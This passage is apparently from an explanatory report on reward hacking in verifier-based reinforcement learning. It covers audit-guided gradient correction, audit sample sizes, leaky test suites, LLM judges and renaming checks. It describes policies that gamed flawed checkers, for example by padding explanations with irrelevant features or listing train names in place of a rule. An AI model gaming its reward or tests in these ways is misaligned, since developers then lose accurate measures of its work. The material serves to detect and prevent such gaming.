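A developer who knows that the checker has accepted both correct and wrong outputs still can't tell from the record which are which. The record would be the same if the correct outputs were wrong and the wrong ones correct. An adjustment that makes errors rarer would, if the two groups were swapped, make correct outputs rarer instead. So no method based on the record alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct work.

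The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible world, but a particular monitor may still work well on a particular task. It needs information that excludes one of the worlds, such as extra tests, trusted labels or knowledge of what should not affect an answer. Someone who has read the packing problem can exclude world A by looking at the program. A sudden jump in reward is suspicious only to someone who already believes that legitimate progress would be slower.

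### Steering training with audits

An audit checks a sample of outputs more reliably than the automatic checker does, but at greater expense. Moya and colleagues use audits of accepted outputs to correct the training itself.

Let g be the gradient of the pass rate, the direction in which ordinary training moves the model's parameters. Let h be the gradient of the probability of accepted errors, which the developer estimates from the errors that the audits find. The obvious correction is to move against h as well, but this can slow the growth of correct outputs. The researchers therefore remove the part of h that lies along g. What remains, h⊥, is at right angles to g, and the corrected step is

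g − λ × h⊥

where λ sets the strength of the correction. This leaves the growth of the pass rate unchanged at that moment. If the checker accepts all correct work, whatever growth the correction takes from errors therefore goes to correct outputs.

For example, let g = (1, 0), h = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 1. Then h⊥ is (0, 0.8), and the rates of change are:

| Step | Pass rate | Accepted errors | Correct outputs |
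|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training: (1, 0) | +1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Subtract h: (0.4, −0.8) | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| Subtract h⊥: (1, −0.8) | +1 | −0.04 | +1.04 |

With λ = 0.5, errors would still grow, at a rate of 0.28. If h pointed in exactly the same direction as g, h⊥ would be zero and the correction would do nothing.

Developers can estimate h without auditing every accepted output. If they audit a random quarter of them and count each error four times, the estimate is right on average, though noisier than one from a full audit.

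The researchers tested this correction on their digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had left only 2.2% of answers correct. With it, 97.2% were correct when the audits covered every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter. This worked much better than using a perfect checker on every tenth step in the planted-error experiments, which only delayed the failures. But a program could audit these answers exactly and with almost no compute. In a batch like those at EPFL, with about 630 accepted proofs, auditing a quarter would mean about 160 audits at every training step.

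A developer who uses an audit to steer training needs a separate audit to measure the result, because the policy may learn to exploit the first auditor's mistakes, just as it can exploit the checker's.

### How many outputs to audit

Measuring the error rate takes far fewer audits than steering the training. Suppose a share e of accepted outputs are errors. The chance that n randomly chosen accepted outputs contain no error is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives

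e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For n = 300, the upper bound is 0.99%, so if 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs contain no errors, the error rate among accepted outputs is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors less than 5% of the time.

| Outputs audited, with no error found | Error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
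| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor is always right. If the auditor notices only half of the errors, finding none in 300 outputs supports a limit of about 2%.

The error rate among accepted outputs can be low overall but high on hard tasks. In the earlier example of an easy and a hard task, before training, errors made up 1% of all accepted outputs but 91% of those on the hard task. A random sample of 300 accepted outputs would contain only one or two from the hard task, and about one sample in five would contain none. Developers can avoid this by sampling easy and hard tasks separately.

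An audit's result also applies only to the policy that wrote the sampled outputs, so a developer has to repeat the audit during training, with fresh outputs each time. Suppose 0.1% of accepted outputs exploit a loophole. An audit of 300 accepted outputs has a 74% chance of missing it. If training then doubles the odds of the loophole every 20 steps, about half of all accepted outputs will exploit it 200 steps later.

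### Auditing a test suite before training

Some checker errors are already visible in the untrained model's output. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked for them in MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. For each problem, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model and kept those that passed the original tests. The problem's leakiness is the share of these programs that failed the extra tests.

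Zhang then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the problems for 400 steps. The reward came from the original tests in five runs and from the extra tests in five others. Zhang preregistered the study, writing down the main hypotheses and the method of analysis before collecting the data.

The reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra ones. On 292 problems kept out of training, which Zhang always scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower than those trained on the extra tests. The gap was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The leaky original tests had inflated the reward without measurably harming the models' ability, so a developer who used the training reward to measure ability would have been misled.

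Leakiness predicted where false rewards would occur. Its rank correlation with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 0.80, where 1 would mean the two rankings of problems were identical. On the 77 problems the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these doubtful rewards.

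Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models. Across all three models, the audit gave a clean result to three problems where more than half of the rewarded programs later failed the extra tests. The untrained models had passed each of these problems only once or four times in 16 attempts, so the audit had few programs to check. By Zhang's calculation, which is slightly stricter than the one above, four clean programs are compatible with a leakiness of up to 60%, and one with up to 98%. Programs written during training revealed leaks in 74 problems that had seemed clean.

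The extra tests were sometimes wrong too. Zhang classified all 2,821 of the first model's programs that had been rewarded but failed the extra tests, and found that only 47.6% were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of a faulty test, an invalid input, a different convention or a time limit. Zhang's first estimate was 68.8%, and it fell as the rules for classifying programs improved. Treating every disagreement between the two checkers as an error in the weaker one would have roughly doubled the number of errors counted.

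These results come from small models and short problems. In 800-step runs with two of the models, the share of rewards that were false again did not grow. But for one of the two, the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points.

### Can a language model do the auditing?

In a side experiment, Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro read programs without running them and rate how likely each was to be correct. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated a correct program above a false positive 89% of the time when a small model had written the programs, and 62% of the time when it had written them itself. Guessing would give 50%.

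A second judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, did about as badly on the same programs. The difficulty may therefore come more from the programs than from judging one's own work, since a strong model's mistakes can be hard for other strong models to spot. The experiment covered only two judges and one set of problems.

If the pattern holds more widely, a language model that audits well early in training may do worse as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi describe similar evidence from outside training, where one judge without an answer key rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones.

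### Predicting the kind of failure

Zhang's audit estimates how much wrong work a checker accepts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a policy would learn from a flawed checker. This required a task where a computer could calculate the true score of every output.

They chose access rules, which decide whether to allow or block an AI agent's request to use a tool. A request has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, and these can combine in 124,416 ways. A computer can try every combination and so work out which features decided any request. The policy's job is to explain a decision by citing those features. Leaving aside small penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, its true score is

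F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

where P is the share of cited features that matter and R is the share of necessary features that the explanation cites.

The researchers built seven kinds of flawed checker. Before training, they tested most of them on explanations whose quality they had fixed in advance. They measured each tested checker's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether it overrated explanations on average (optimistic) or underrated them (pessimistic).

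They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each checker. The model's true score on held-out tasks was 0.731 at the start. Where two final scores are given, they come from two random seeds.

| Checker | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
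| Requires only that the cited features be sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The sufficiency checker is the clearest case of reward hacking. By the end of the first run, its average score for the policy's explanations was 0.940, while their true score had fallen to 0.667. The policy had learned to cite features that didn't matter. For example, if three features decide a request and an explanation cites those three and five others, the eight features are certainly sufficient, but precision (P) is only 3/8 and the true score is 0.55.

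The checker that looked only at the decision had a worse selection error but did less damage. The policy almost always stated the right decision, so all the explanations in a group usually got the same reward, and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. To predict this kind of failure, developers also need to measure how often the rewards within a group differ in a short trial run.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, compared with training on the exact score, as

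damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps on which rewards differ. They fitted β at 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In a second set of runs, with different software and models, the values were only 0.57 and 0.18. Optimistic checkers still did more harm for a given selection error, and the sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten replication runs. But the size of the damage varied too much for the formula to predict it.

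The audit was also accurate for a language-model judge. In the audit, the judge's scores were slightly pessimistic and its selection error was only 0.090. The policy trained with it reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact checker. The researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit the judge, because it was overrating explanations when training began.

Developers relying on some common warning signs would have missed the padding. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but the explanations became shorter. On real access policies, the padding model had the highest average F1 of any version, because citing nearly everything happened to raise the score there. Only its precision, P, showed the padding.

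A developer who trains a model to translate mathematics into Lean could run a similar audit with pairs of faithful and faulty translations. *Fuzzing*, a standard software testing method, could supply more cases by feeding the checker many generated outputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing to checkers before training. The faults it covers include accepting a program's printed output as proof that the program works.

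### Renaming the parts of a task

A developer can sometimes expose false positives without knowing the right answer. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles in which a model is given several trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to find the rule that separates them. For example, if train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car.

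The usual checker applies the answer to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the correct directions, so the answer "train0 goes east and train1 goes west" passes although it contains no rule. A second checker changes the names of the trains and cars but keeps their colours and other properties. The rule about red cars still works on the renamed puzzle, but the list of directions fails because train0 no longer exists.

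The researchers gave 1,000 puzzles to a range of models and counted the answers that passed the first checker but failed the second. GPT-5 nano gave such answers to 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, and GPT-5 mini, at its highest reasoning effort, to 59. GPT-5 gave only four across all 1,000 puzzles. Some of these answers were lists disguised as rules, for example that a train goes east if it has this car, or that car, and so on, with each car identified by name.

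Models trained without RLVR never took the shortcut, but neither did two of the three OLMo models trained with it. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. A controlled experiment gives better evidence of the cause. The researchers trained OLMo-3-7B twice for about 500 steps, once with each checker. When they trained with the first checker, the rewards from both checkers rose together until about step 250. The first checker's reward then kept rising while the second's levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. When they trained with the second checker, the gap stayed near zero.

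The theorem about training records doesn't apply to the second checker, because that checker uses an outside fact, that names shouldn't matter. Mei and Douglas's vacuity check is similar, but it changes the goal, so a genuine proof should fail. Neither check catches every shortcut. For example, an answer that described each eastbound train by its full set of properties would pass the renaming check even though it is just a list. A developer who adds such a check to the reward therefore needs another one to monitor the result.

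### Setting an agent to attack the statements

In formal mathematics, an auditor can also try to prove more than should be possible. Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues (2026) did this for a geometry theorem in *The LeBrun–Salamon Conjecture Is True in Dimensions up to 56*. They had checked much of their proof in Lean, but Lean's library lacked many of the results they needed, so the Lean version assumed 48 results from the literature. If any of these were false as written in Lean, the theorem could be vacuous, and Lean would still accept it.

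The researchers had an agent running GPT-6 Astra test the assumptions for several hours. It had to either find a counterexample to one of them or use them to prove the next case of the conjecture, which the researchers believed was out of reach. A proof would have suggested that the assumptions were too strong. The agent didn't find one, but it found that two of the 48 assumptions were wrong. One was a faithful translation of a false statement in the literature, and the other didn't match its source.

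The researchers corrected both and then proved all but 17 of the assumptions in Lean. They had also written about 500 definitions, and they estimate that 40 to 50 of these would take significant work to verify. They have not built an example in Lean of a space that meets the definitions, so the definitions could in principle describe nothing. They consider building such examples more important than removing more assumptions.

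Having an agent work for hours on each of the hundreds of thousands of statements in a training set would be impractical. It makes more sense to spend that time on definitions that many statements share, because a mistake in a shared definition creates the same loophole in every statement that uses it.

### What to log and report

The most useful thing to log is a trusted score alongside the reward, measured on tasks kept out of training. The other records help to explain a gap between the two:

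| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Verdict and reason for every attempt, by task | A few faulty tasks supply many of the rewards |
| Share of timeouts | The policy has learned to stall |
| Share of groups in which all rewards are equal | The checker has stopped teaching the policy anything |
| Simple features of accepted outputs, such as the tactics used | The policy has settled on a template |
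| The outputs themselves | Old rewards were false, once someone finds a new fault in the checker |

Saved outputs matter because faults often come to light late, as the one behind DeepSeek's fake proofs did.

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for published results. Researchers would report the checker's version and settings, results from several random seeds and more than one family of models, and scores for the final policy as well as the best one. They would also report false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

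Estimating these rates requires auditing rejected outputs as well as accepted ones. In the original table of 1,000 attempts, an auditor would find errors in about 9% of the 350 accepted outputs and correct work in about 12% of the 650 rejected ones. Applied to the full table, these percentages give about 30 false positives and 80 false negatives, from which the developer can calculate the rates of 5% and 20%.

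An audit report should say who or what did the checking, how the developer drew the sample, and which version of the policy wrote the outputs. For example, "At step 500, two reviewers read 300 proofs drawn at random from those accepted at that step. They found no errors, so the error rate at that step is below 1% with 95% confidence."
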